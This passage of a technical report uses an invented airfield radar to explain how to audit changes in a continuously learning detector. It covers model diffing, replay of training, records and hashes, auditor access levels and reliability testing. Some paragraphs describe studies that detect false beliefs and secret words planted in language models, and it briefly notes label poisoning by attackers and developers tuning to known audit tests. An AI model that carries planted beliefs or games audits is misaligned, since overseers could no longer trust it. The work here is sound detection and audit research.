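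Nair and colleagues took another route. They fit one set of rules to the old model, then fit a second set to the new model while discouraging unnecessary differences. The second fit minimises

(errors in imitating the new model) + c × n × (number of old rules dropped)

where n is the number of records and c sets the size of the penalty. An algorithm then pairs each old rule with its closest new one, for example by dividing the number of cases both rules cover by the number that either covers.

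They tested this on seven tabular datasets with three common kinds of model, none of them a neural network. To plant a change, they picked one rule and flipped the training labels of cases it covered. The comparison recovered almost every planted change when they flipped most of the labels and kept c small. With a large c, old rules survived even when the data no longer supported them.

For a small group, this setting can decide whether the comparison shows a change. With 10,000 tracks and c = 0.001, the penalty for dropping an old rule equals ten errors. Suppose version A's rule for small drones is too broad to describe version B well. A narrower rule can prevent at most six errors, one for each lost drone, so the old rule stays and the comparison shows no change. With c = 0.0001, the penalty equals one error, and the narrower rule can replace the old one.

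The rules are also still surrogates, and in one of Nair and colleagues' examples they matched one model on 94% of cases but the other on only 81%. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a joint tree for both models, which lets people see each difference alongside what the models have in common.

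These methods need features that people understand. If the radar network works directly on spectrograms, engineers can still describe each track by its measured speed, size and modulation, and fit the rules to those measurements. The rules then show which targets the change affects, but not what caused it.

### Importance scores that follow the learning

A detector that learns continuously has no separate versions unless someone saves copies. Engineers can still track how much it relies on each feature. Permutation importance measures this by replacing one feature's value with a value from another track and recording how much the error rises. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, update the score each time a new example arrives:

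new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (error with the substituted value − error with the real value)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old examples lose influence on the running score. Setting α to 2/(N + 1) roughly averages over the last N examples, so α = 0.001 gives a window of about 2,000 tracks. If the true importance of rotor modulation fell suddenly, the score would take 693 tracks to cover half the drop. With a larger α, the score would react faster, but random variation between tracks would affect it more.

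Fumagalli and colleagues plotted these scores for a stream of electricity data. When the data drifted, the model adapted and the importance of its features changed, with no visible change in performance. The scores are therefore a useful addition to accuracy figures, because a detector can start to rely on different features while still seeming to perform well.

*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) uses the same update with a different measurement. For each example, it adds the features to the model's input one at a time in random order and records how much each one reduces the error. On average, the scores add up to the model's whole improvement over a constant guess, as Shapley values do for a single output. The team also showed that the standard calculation, which assumes a fixed model and dataset, gives wrong scores if either changes during the calculation.

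When the software fills in the features it hasn't revealed yet, it can either account for the relationships between features or ignore them. The two options give noticeably different scores when features are correlated, and Muschalik and colleagues leave the choice to the user. An authority that compares scores from two manufacturers, or from two years, should check that both sets use the same option.

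Both teams tested their methods on standard datasets and data streams, and neither study reports results on radar. The invented radar would expose two weaknesses, because the formula needs the right answer for every example and the airfield's labels come partly from dismissed alarms. If operators tend to dismiss drones with faint modulation, a model that learns to ignore faint modulation will match the labels better. The score for modulation would then gradually fall while the measured error improved, so the change would look like successful learning.

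Small drones are also too rare to affect an average much. They make up 0.4% of the test tracks, so even if modulation became useless for all of them, its importance, measured as a rise in the error rate, would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points. The engineers could keep a separate score for small drones, but it would take 25,000 tracks to collect 100 of them.

A change in the traffic can also move the scores without any change in the model. To rule this out, the engineers can calculate the importance of each feature for saved copies of versions A and B, using the same labelled tracks. Any difference must then come from the parameters. The comparison shows which feature is involved, but not what in the training data caused the shift.

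### Comparing features inside the two networks

Researchers who work on language models have developed most of the methods for comparing the insides of two networks, an activity they call model diffing. The best-known tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models. For each input it finds a single set of feature strengths z, then uses them to rebuild the activations of both models:

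activations in the old model ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

activations in the new model ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + …

Each feature has one vector in the old model and another in the new one. If the old vector has almost no length and the new one is long, the feature appears to be new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many features that look new after training were already in the old model. They compared a small Google language model, Gemma 2 2B, before and after it was trained for conversation. The standard crosscoder penalises long directions, so if a feature is present but weak in the old model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. The crosscoder can also describe one shared concept with different features in each model, so the concept looks lost in one place and new in another. The team measured how well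 each supposedly new feature's direction explained the old model's activations, and most of the 3,176 features failed this check for being new.

A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features for each batch of inputs, without penalising length, largely avoided the problem. It found features for users stating something false and for several kinds of harmful request. To test how the features affected predictions, the team added them to the old model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the new model. Adding the half that scored as most specific to the new model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%.

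The description was still far from complete. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild contained at least as much of the difference as all its features together. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This matters for version B because a new "bird" feature would need a different repair from an old one that has begun to respond to drones.

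*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a toy example in which an apparent difference between models came partly from how the crosscoder was trained. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes the opposite error, that crosscoders tend to miss features unique to one model because shared features help more with reconstruction. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) avoids the question of which features are new by modelling only the change in the network's computation. This works only for a model and its own updated version, as with versions A and B.

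Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, concentrate on small, local changes, the kind that ordinary crosscoders miss. They reserve most of the feature list for differences and add a term to the training error:

(actual difference in activations − difference predicted from the reserved features)²

Researchers tested ten language models in which a known change had been planted, such as a false belief or a secret word. When they strengthened or weakened the features they found, the models' behaviour changed as expected. This limited causal evidence shows that a feature drives the behaviour, but not which training examples produced the feature.

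A simpler method subtracts one model's activations from the other's and averages the result. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this on the first few words of random web pages unrelated to the extra training. They turned the average difference into related words and produced samples of text by adding the difference back into the model. An AI agent given these words and samples identified the general subject of the extra training for 91% of 33 language models. The best agent without them managed 39%, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions.

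The traces depended on how narrow the training was. They became much weaker when the researchers mixed in even one unrelated text for every ten training texts, and broad conversational training left little or no trace. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to a single subject. Version B learned from everything that flew past the airfield, and only a few of the thousands of tracks had wrong labels, so it probably resembles the cases with mixed or broad training, where this method fails.

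In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success with diluted training and needed only the models' outputs. A language model gives every possible next word a score. They subtracted the old model's scores from the new model's at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and counted which words had gained most often. This worked better than subtracting activations at every level of dilution they tried. On a large model with 52 planted false beliefs, such as that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, these words pointed to about a third of the beliefs. Different texts exposed different beliefs. For example, one about colour words in Spanish answers appeared when the texts were Spanish or multilingual. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass.

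*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed to describe one model in text and uses it to describe the difference between two. For most of the models trained to hide a secret word, the descriptions identified the word. At the airfield, nobody knows what the training changed between successive versions, and the paper leaves that case for future work.

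All the experiments on crosscoders, activation differences and output scores described here used language models, and none shows that the methods work on a sensor detector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists an application to models that combine images and text, which is about the closest this work comes to sensor detectors. A radar network has no vocabulary that engineers could translate a difference into. The amount of data is another obstacle, since Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoders on about 200 million word fragments.

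Subtracting one version's output scores from the other's is easy to apply here, though. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.50, and a small drone that scored 0.95 in version A scores 0.55 in version B. Both versions detect the drone, so a count of negative flips leaves it out, but a little more learning in the same direction would push its score below the threshold. The engineers should therefore compare scores on the 32 small drones that version B still detects as well as the six it lost. They should use small drones because the scores on ordinary bird traffic might not have changed.

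### Diagnosing version B

The following results are invented, but engineers could run every step with saved copies of both versions, the test tracks and a record of the data version B learned from.

In the paired test, version B missed six drones that version A had detected. A decision tree trained only on the drones picks out a group of 15 that fly slower than 8 metres a second and have faint rotor modulation. Version A detected 13 of these and version B detects 7, so the group contains all six losses. Because the engineers found this group by searching, they test the idea with an experiment. When they strengthen only the modulation in the six lost tracks, version B detects five of them. When they raise only the speed, it detects one. Version B seems to need stronger rotor modulation than version A did.

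Next they look for the change inside the network. Both versions have the same layers, so the engineers can run a track through the first few layers of version A and pass the result to the remaining layers of version B. With two layers from version A, the combined network still misses all six drones. With five, it detects five of them. The harmful changes are therefore mostly in layers three to five.

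A hybrid of two networks can fail simply because its halves no longer work together, so this experiment needs a control. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that replacing activations this way disrupted one model almost regardless of what was replaced, apparently because its two versions differed so much. The engineers therefore run the hybrids on the drones that both versions detect, and the hybrids still detect nearly all of them.

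The engineers now know which drones version B no longer detects, which feature is involved and roughly where in the network the change happened, but they don't yet know the cause. Operators may have mislabelled drones as birds, for example, or small drones may have been so rare in the training data that the network lost the ability to detect them. To find out, the engineers have to change the training data and repeat the training.

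The engineers start with the 118 tracks that operators dismissed. Someone compares these with camera footage and finds that 19 were drones. The engineers then restart from version A and replay the three months of learning four times.

| Invented replay, starting from version A | Small drones detected, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original tracks and labels | 32 |
| The 19 mislabelled drones left out | 37 |
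| The 19 mislabelled drones relabelled as drones | 38 |
| 19 correctly labelled birds left out | 32 |

The first replay reproduces the loss, which suggests that the record of the learning is complete enough to use. Leaving out the mislabelled drones brings back five of the six. If the network had forgotten small drones for lack of examples, removing 19 tracks wouldn't have helped, and only the correctly labelled drones in the third replay would have. The last replay shows that removing 19 arbitrary tracks has no effect.

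The engineers repeat each replay ten times, with the tracks in a different order each time, because Yan and colleagues' results show that retraining alone changes which cases a network gets wrong. With the original labels, the retrained model detects 31 to 33 small drones. With the mislabelled tracks removed, it detects 36 to 38. The ranges don't overlap, so the wrong labels are very likely the main cause.

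The third replay also gives them a candidate to replace version B. If the new version keeps the gains on large drones and birds, the airfield may not have to give up those gains to maintain performance on small drones, although the new version would need its own approval.

The replays can't show whether the wrong labels came from tired operators or from an attacker. To find out, engineers need evidence from outside the model, such as records of who dismissed each alarm, when, and what was on the screen at the time.

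## Records and access needed to audit a change

The diagnosis of version B relied on saved versions, stored tracks and a usable log of the learning. Nobody can create these afterwards, so engineers have to decide what to keep before they know what will go wrong.

### Retracing the change to version B

Suppose a pilot reports a small drone near the runway that the hypothetical radar never flagged. An auditor starts by finding out when the radar stopped recognising such drones. If the radar saved a copy of its parameters every night, there are 90 copies, and running the 40 small drones through all of them takes only 3,600 classifications. A binary search would test only about seven copies, but it works only if performance fell once and never recovered. In this case, the radar recognises 37 or 38 of the 40 drones until day 40, but only 32 by day 55.

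The auditor then recovers the copies from those two days and confirms that the radar ran them. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file does. If the radar logged the hash of its current parameters beside each output, the auditor can compute the hash of the saved copy and compare it with the logged one.

Next, the auditor runs the same recorded echoes through both copies. Suppose a technician had also installed new signal-processing software on day 47. The auditor then tests each copy's parameters with both the old and new software. The system detects 38 small drones with the day 40 parameters and 32 with the day 55 parameters, whichever software it uses, so the software didn't cause the loss.

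Comparison tools can show how the two copies differ, but to find the cause the auditor needs the training examples from those 15 days, with their labels and the source of each label. Most of the 19 mislabelled drones date from this period. The operator log shows that several people at their usual workstations dismissed them, mostly within two seconds and while an aircraft was on final approach. That looks like haste, although an attacker with stolen passwords could produce the same pattern.

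Finally, the auditor retrains without the suspected examples, keeping all the other labels as recorded, as in the replays described earlier. But a radar that had never learned from the 19 wrong labels would have raised different alarms in later weeks, and nobody knows how operators would have responded to them. The replay therefore measures the effect of the 19 labels when the rest of the record is held fixed, which may not be exactly how the airfield's radar would have turned out without them.

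| Step | Records needed | Consequence if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the time of the change | Dated copies of the parameters, and a hash beside each output | The change could have happened at any time in three months |
| Recover both versions | Parameters, network layout, alarm threshold and software for each hash | Nobody can test version A again |
| Replay the same inputs | Recorded echoes, and the software and hardware configuration | A fault in signal processing may look like a fault in the model |
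| Trace the difference to data or labels | Training examples in order, labels and their source, operator actions and what was on the screen | The auditor can't find out how a wrong label arose |
| Retrain without the suspected data | All of the above, plus random seeds and training settings | The suspected cause remains untested |

### What a hash can prove

European rules already require weighing and measuring instruments to keep evidence of any intervention in their software. Esche, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, describe the international guidance, D31, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology revised in 2023. In its example of a large neural network, version control identifies the network's layout and a hash identifies its weights, which are stored outside the instrument. An inspector who doubts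 a measurement can retrieve the weights that produced it. But the archive grows with every update, and the inspector still has to work out whether those weights were good enough.

Esche and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only inputs and outputs. A second model learns to predict the first one's outputs, and the system issues a warning if the second model's recent accuracy falls too far. Their experiments allowed a drop of 3%. Versions A and B disagree on only 63 of 10,000 test tracks, or 0.63%, so this change could easily pass without a warning. The second model also keeps learning while its accuracy is acceptable, so it could gradually learn the same error as the radar. This method saves a lot of storage, but it can't replace saved versions in an audit.

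Hashes can also tie a whole set of records together. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies of how developers put such controls into practice, describes a system that hashes the data, preparation scripts, settings and weights separately, combines the results into a single hash and stores it in a ledger outside the developer's control. If someone later edits a label to hide a mistake, the combined hash no longer matches. However, a match proves only that the records are unchanged, so it would not reveal that a drone was originally mislabelled "bird" on day 43.

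### Why a replay may produce different weights

Computers round nearly every calculation, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware.

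*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons why repeating a training run may give a different result. One chip may round once when it multiplies and adds, while another rounds twice. The same random seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics processor and an Apple one. Changing the number of machines used for training can also change the order of the examples. For a radar, a log accurate only to the second wouldn't show which of two tracks recorded in the same second came first, so the software should number every training example.

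Each learning step starts from the previous step's result, so a tiny difference can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial parameters led to vastly different final models. Models with different weights can still perform similarly, as they did in the repeated replays of version B's learning. An auditor who can't reproduce version B exactly can check whether its results fall within the range of results from the replays.

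Exact replay is possible. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, adding the numbers in every sum in a fixed order. They provide a hash for each of about 81,000 training steps and a full copy of the model every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun a step on ordinary hardware and check that it matches to the last bit. They estimate that this method costs about five times as much as optimised standard software.

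Their method works across different makes of hardware, which is more than most audits need. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), fixing the order of additions when running language models reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. A radar manufacturer could use software that gives repeatable results on one type of processor and keep a spare unit for audits. Reproducing that unit's results on other equipment would be harder because, according to *Hawkeye* (2026), the specialised matrix circuits in graphics processors add and round in ways that ordinary processors can't easily copy.

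Exact replay is most valuable when the auditor doesn't trust the log. If someone had trained the radar on five tracks and left them out of the log, the hashes would stop matching at that step. An approximate replay would probably miss this, because its weights never match exactly, even when the log is complete.

### How often to save a copy

Periodic snapshots limit how far a replay can diverge from the original run. With nightly copies, the auditor can restart from a known version each day and compare the result with the next night's copy. If part of the log is corrupt, the auditor can't replay that day but can still replay the rest of the three months. A snapshot has to include everything the next learning step depends on. Besides the weights, this usually means the training method's running averages, the position in the sequence of examples and the state of the random number generator.

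Suppose the invented radar's network has 5 million parameters and its training method keeps two running averages for each. At 4 bytes per number, a snapshot of the parameters and averages takes 5 million × 3 × 4 bytes, or 60 megabytes. The radar learns from 18,000 tracks in 90 days and updates its parameters after each track.

| Snapshots kept | Storage | Average number of updates between snapshots |
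|---|---|---|
| Start and end only | 0.12 GB | 18,000 |
| Every night | 5.4 GB | 200 |
| Every hour | 130 GB | 8 |
| After every update | 1,080 GB | 1 |

Nightly snapshots are a good compromise here. The spectrograms of all 18,000 tracks add 9 GB at half a megabyte each, and a 32-byte hash for every update adds less than a megabyte. The total is about 14.4 GB.

The raw echoes could need far more storage. At 50 megabytes per track they would take 900 GB, so the manufacturer might keep them only for tracks that raised an alarm and a random 5% of the others. Auditors could not then check how the signal processing handled any missed drone outside that sample. A much larger network would also need far more storage for its parameters. At the same 12 bytes per parameter, each snapshot of the Gensyn model would take about 19 GB.

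### What EASA wants recordings to reconstruct

The three uses of recordings behind EASA's objective EXP-09 have different requirements for what a system stores. Safety monitoring by the organisation that uses the system includes checking whether the organisation's precautions work. At the airfield, that might mean finding out whether controllers check slow, silent tracks by camera after a briefing. EASA treats this as part of the organisation's safety management and compares it to airlines' routine analysis of flight data.

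The developer needs recordings for continuous safety assessment, to detect deviations from expected behaviour and problems in how the system works with people or other equipment. EASA gives the example of inputs drifting away from the conditions the developer originally assumed. The radar's manufacturer might combine recordings from many airfields and notice a new type of drone before enough of them have appeared at any one airfield.

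For both uses, EASA expects the recordings to contain enough information to identify each deviation, when it happened and how serious it was. They should also be sufficient to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it, and to follow trends over longer periods. People entitled to the data need timely and complete access, and tools that convert it into a readable form.

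These requirements work well for false alarms but poorly for missed drones. In the radar's recording, a missed drone looks like any other track that raised no alarm, so nobody can identify the miss without another source, such as camera footage or a pilot's report. The airfield would need to store those sources with matching timestamps.

Accident investigators need to reconstruct what the system and its user did before a specific event. They need the sequence of inputs and outputs, and enough other information to identify any relevant unexpected behaviour and when cooperation between the user and the system began to break down. EASA notes that this may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. If the radar displayed an alarm but another window covered it, investigators with only a log of outputs could wrongly conclude that the controller had seen it. The storage must hold data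 for long periods without power, and on an aircraft it must also survive a crash. EASA says official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue until the system stops. The same equipment may serve more than one use. None of the three descriptions mentions the model's parameters, which makes sense for a frozen model. EASA covers that model's training data and tools under configuration management, where it also asks for versioning, reproducibility and archiving. A detector that learns in service needs a link between its operational records and its configuration management records, which a parameter hash in every operational entry would provide.

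### How much an outside auditor may see

A manufacturer's own engineers can open all these files, but an outside auditor may not be able to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations. With white-box access, auditors can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the model's history and use, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

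An auditor with black-box access to version B would find that it misses 8 of 40 small drones, but could not tell that this is a change from version A. With access to version A as well, the auditor could run the paired test. Swapping layers between the versions requires white-box access, and finding the 19 wrong labels requires outside-the-box access. A detector that is still learning might learn from the auditor's test tracks, so the auditor should query a frozen copy.

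Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. A model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare or planted failures. With queries alone, they also can't test the parts of a system separately, for example to learn whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. With more access, auditors can search for failures using the model's gradients, trace problems to the training data and check a claimed repair by comparing the old and new weights.

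*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it provides concrete evidence of how a system behaves and can be used with any kind of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. Google, however, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

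An audit of a change has to establish its cause as well as measure performance. Google has a point about performance, since reading version B's code would be a poor way to find out how many small drones it detects. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about establishing causes. Their case is strongest for outside-the-box access, because auditors needed the label records and the retraining test to determine what had gone wrong with version B.

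Manufacturers object that auditors could leak trade secrets. A leak could also compromise security, because someone with version B's weights could search for a flight path that it classifies as a bird's. The records may also contain operators' names, voices and mistakes, which raises privacy concerns. An auditor who needs to know whether one person dismissed all 19 alarms can work with code numbers while someone else keeps the key that links them to names.

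To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, use them to write tests, and submit the tests to run on the real model and data. Such a service is hard to design because certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model, even though a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share. The service therefore needs a way to settle disputes over individual requests.

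Casper and colleagues also suggest bringing auditors to a secure room at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Financial auditing offers legal models, including confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. They think these measures could make the risk of leaks from auditors comparable to the risk from employees. For one radar with a few network versions, a visit with a spare unit in the room is probably simpler than building a secure remote service.

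### Continuous auditing in practice

An auditor who visits once a year could miss version B if the radar developed the fault and lost it again between visits. Gaps between audits typically last six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, which describes a scheme meant to close them. The developer first defines the risks and quality requirements and sets up automatic collection of evidence, such as datasets, parameters, test results and feature importances. An outside auditor receives this evidence through a standard interface, assesses it continuously and reports to an authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

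The scheme can test only written requirements. It could catch the loss in version B within days if a requirement covered small drones. Without that requirement, version B would pass every day, and more frequent audits would not reveal the loss.

Practice is well behind these proposals. Nirujan and colleagues found designs for continuous recertification in railways and aviation, and for software that blocks an update if any required evidence is missing. But few of the 44 studies they reviewed tested their methods over long periods in real use. Nirujan and colleagues also cite an analysis by Foalem and colleagues of 85 open-source projects that use tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. Developers mostly logged technical details such as training metrics and settings, and rarely kept performance figures for subgroups. Since these developers had already chosen such tools, projects without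 them may well keep less.

Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, is one of the more practical schemes in the review. It compares the outputs of imaging software at several hospitals with radiologists' reports. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and local staff review cases where the two disagree. The registry can reveal missed findings as well as false alarms, because radiologists write a report whether or not the software flags anything. However, the extracted diagnoses can be wrong, and a radiologist who has seen the software's output may be influenced by it. To avoid the same influence at the airfield, whoever checks a random sample of tracks should do so without seeing what the radar reported.

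## How much test evidence survives an update

Engineers can use complete records to work out how version B of the invented radar came to differ from version A, but they need test evidence to show that version B, or a repaired successor, is fit for use. The most convincing tests are expensive because they require flying real drones past the radar, so developers want to keep as much of the old evidence as they can.

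### How many drones a single version has to find

Suppose a detector misses each drone with probability p, and one miss makes another neither more nor less likely. It then finds n drones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without a miss suggests that p is small, because a poor detector would need a lot of luck to manage it. Engineers who want 95% confidence choose n so that the probability of such luck is at most 5%:

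(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the engineers need to test 299 drones without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%. When p is small, the right-hand side is close to 3 ÷ p. If the detector misses one drone, the engineers need 473 drones to show the same thing, and if it misses two, they need 628.

The invented test set has too few small drones to show a miss rate below 5%. That would take at least 59 small drones with no misses, and the set has only 40. Version A missed two of them, so its true miss rate for small drones could be as high as 15%.

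A detector that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. One that misses 0.5% of drones, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting 299 in a row. The developer therefore needs a detector far better than the requirement, or a longer test that allows some misses.

The formula also assumes independent trials, which 299 passes by the same quadcopter on one dry afternoon are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives conservative bounds that don't require this assumption.

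For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of targets. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). With λ = 10⁻⁹, this chance falls to 0.05 after three billion hours, the figure given earlier for catastrophic failures on an airliner.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether more equipment or better debugging could shorten testing. Their example allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. Debugging did not help enough either. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove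 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that debugging brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. In tests of one command and control system, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. They also showed that a clean record proves little by itself. An observer with no other knowledge who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing.

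Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides if each answer was right. A million simulated drones would show little about the radar if the simulator got the echo of a small propeller wrong.

### Starting the count again

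The strictest policy discards all earlier results whenever the model changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this policy to reliability claims by requiring tests on the same software version. A sound reason for the policy is that a bad repair can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993. They added that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seemed to be to run the program for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

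Suppose the invented radar's manufacturer can stage 20 drone flights a day. Completing 299 flights would take 15 days, so if the manufacturer updated the model every month, it would spend half of each month testing. If the radar installed a new version every night, each version would get 20 test flights, and even with no misses these would show only that its miss rate was below 14%. If the radar updated its parameters after every track, each version would classify a single track, and one success rules out only miss rates of 95% or more.

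Keeping all the old evidence is no better, because version A's record does not show that version B misses 8 of 40 small drones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that current practice is often to keep all the old evidence or none of it, and they look for an option in between.

### A justified belief that the new version is no worse

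An update that fixes a known weakness gives engineers some reason to expect that the new version is no worse than the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed, uses this expectation to calculate how many tests are needed. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts from a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which an assessor can seldom justify in detail. With the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any distribution consistent with them could give.

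Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to a new system that replaces an old one. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system's expected failure probability is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.001) = 10.1%

This is so high because the remaining 10% of doubt includes the possibility that the new system always fails. A few successful tests largely rule this out. In a variant where the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system meets the 1-in-1,000 figure, the worst-case expectation is 11% before testing, 0.5% after ten successes and 0.104% after 1,000. The expectation never falls below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs about the old system do not rule out a rate of exactly 0.1%.

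Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found that a stronger belief allows better results. The assessor has to hold, with confidence φ, that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's true failure rate may be. If the old version has an extremely long record without failure, the worst case comes down to two possibilities. Either the new version fails with a small probability ε, which has probability φ, or it fails with the highest tolerable probability p_r. After n successes, the assessor's confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least

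φ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p_r)ⁿ]

Take another invented detector, with many years of service and no known misses. Let ε be 0.1% and p_r be 1%. The number of successes needed to reach 95% confidence then depends heavily on φ:

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Drones the new version must find without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

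Confidence here means the probability an assessor assigns after the tests, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier 299. But they show that a 50% belief doesn't reduce the testing needed, and that a strong enough belief would replace testing altogether, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note could happen in theory. Overconfidence therefore leads to too little testing. If an assessor claims 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, the 83 successes justify 68% confidence instead of 95%.

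An assessor may hold only the weaker belief that, in general, systems like the new one are no worse than systems like the old one. Good experience with the old system then raises confidence in the new one at first, but can later lower it. In one example, the decline began after about 500 million successes. This can happen because the remaining doubt may lie entirely in cases where the old system is extremely good and the new one isn't, and each further success of the old system makes those cases more likely.

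The strongest justification for φ comes from design. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps the old version and adds an independent safety monitor, so it can fail only where the old version would also have failed. The invented airfield could similarly run versions A and B together and raise an alarm when either does. On the test tracks, the pair would detect 198 of the 200 drones, including 38 of the 40 small ones. If version B's 49 false alarms all come from birds that version A also reports, the pair would raise 98 false alarms, as many as version A alone. The airfield would lose version B's reduction in false alarms, but engineers could be nearly certain that the pair misses no more drones than version A.

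Otherwise, engineers could point to a history of successful updates. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper has a formula that fits this case. If engineers start with no knowledge of the success rate and then see n successes in n attempts, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Supporting a φ of 90% therefore takes eight earlier updates, each shown by its own tests to be no worse than the version it replaced. Nobody had such a history for version B, and learning from dismissed alarms is not a design improvement aimed at a known weakness.

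The most recent work, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, covers a simpler change, in which a self-driving car moves from winter to summer with the same software. They set φ at 90% because difficult conditions made up 9% of summer driving in their example, compared with 14% of winter driving. About 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replaced 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

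### Testing every update on the same drones

Reusing recorded tracks costs almost nothing, but it risks fitting the detector to those tracks. Suppose a developer tests ten candidates on the same tracks from 40 small drones and accepts any that detects at least 38. If each candidate actually detects only 90% of small drones, it has a 22% chance of passing by luck. If the candidates' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. On tracks from 40 new drones, that candidate would again have only a 22% chance of passing.

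The risk grows if developers see which drones each candidate missed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) addresses this by limiting what developers learn from each test. If they learn only whether each update passed, the possible sequences of updates form a tree with two branches at each test. A procedure that controls the chance of error over the whole tree controls it however developers use the results.

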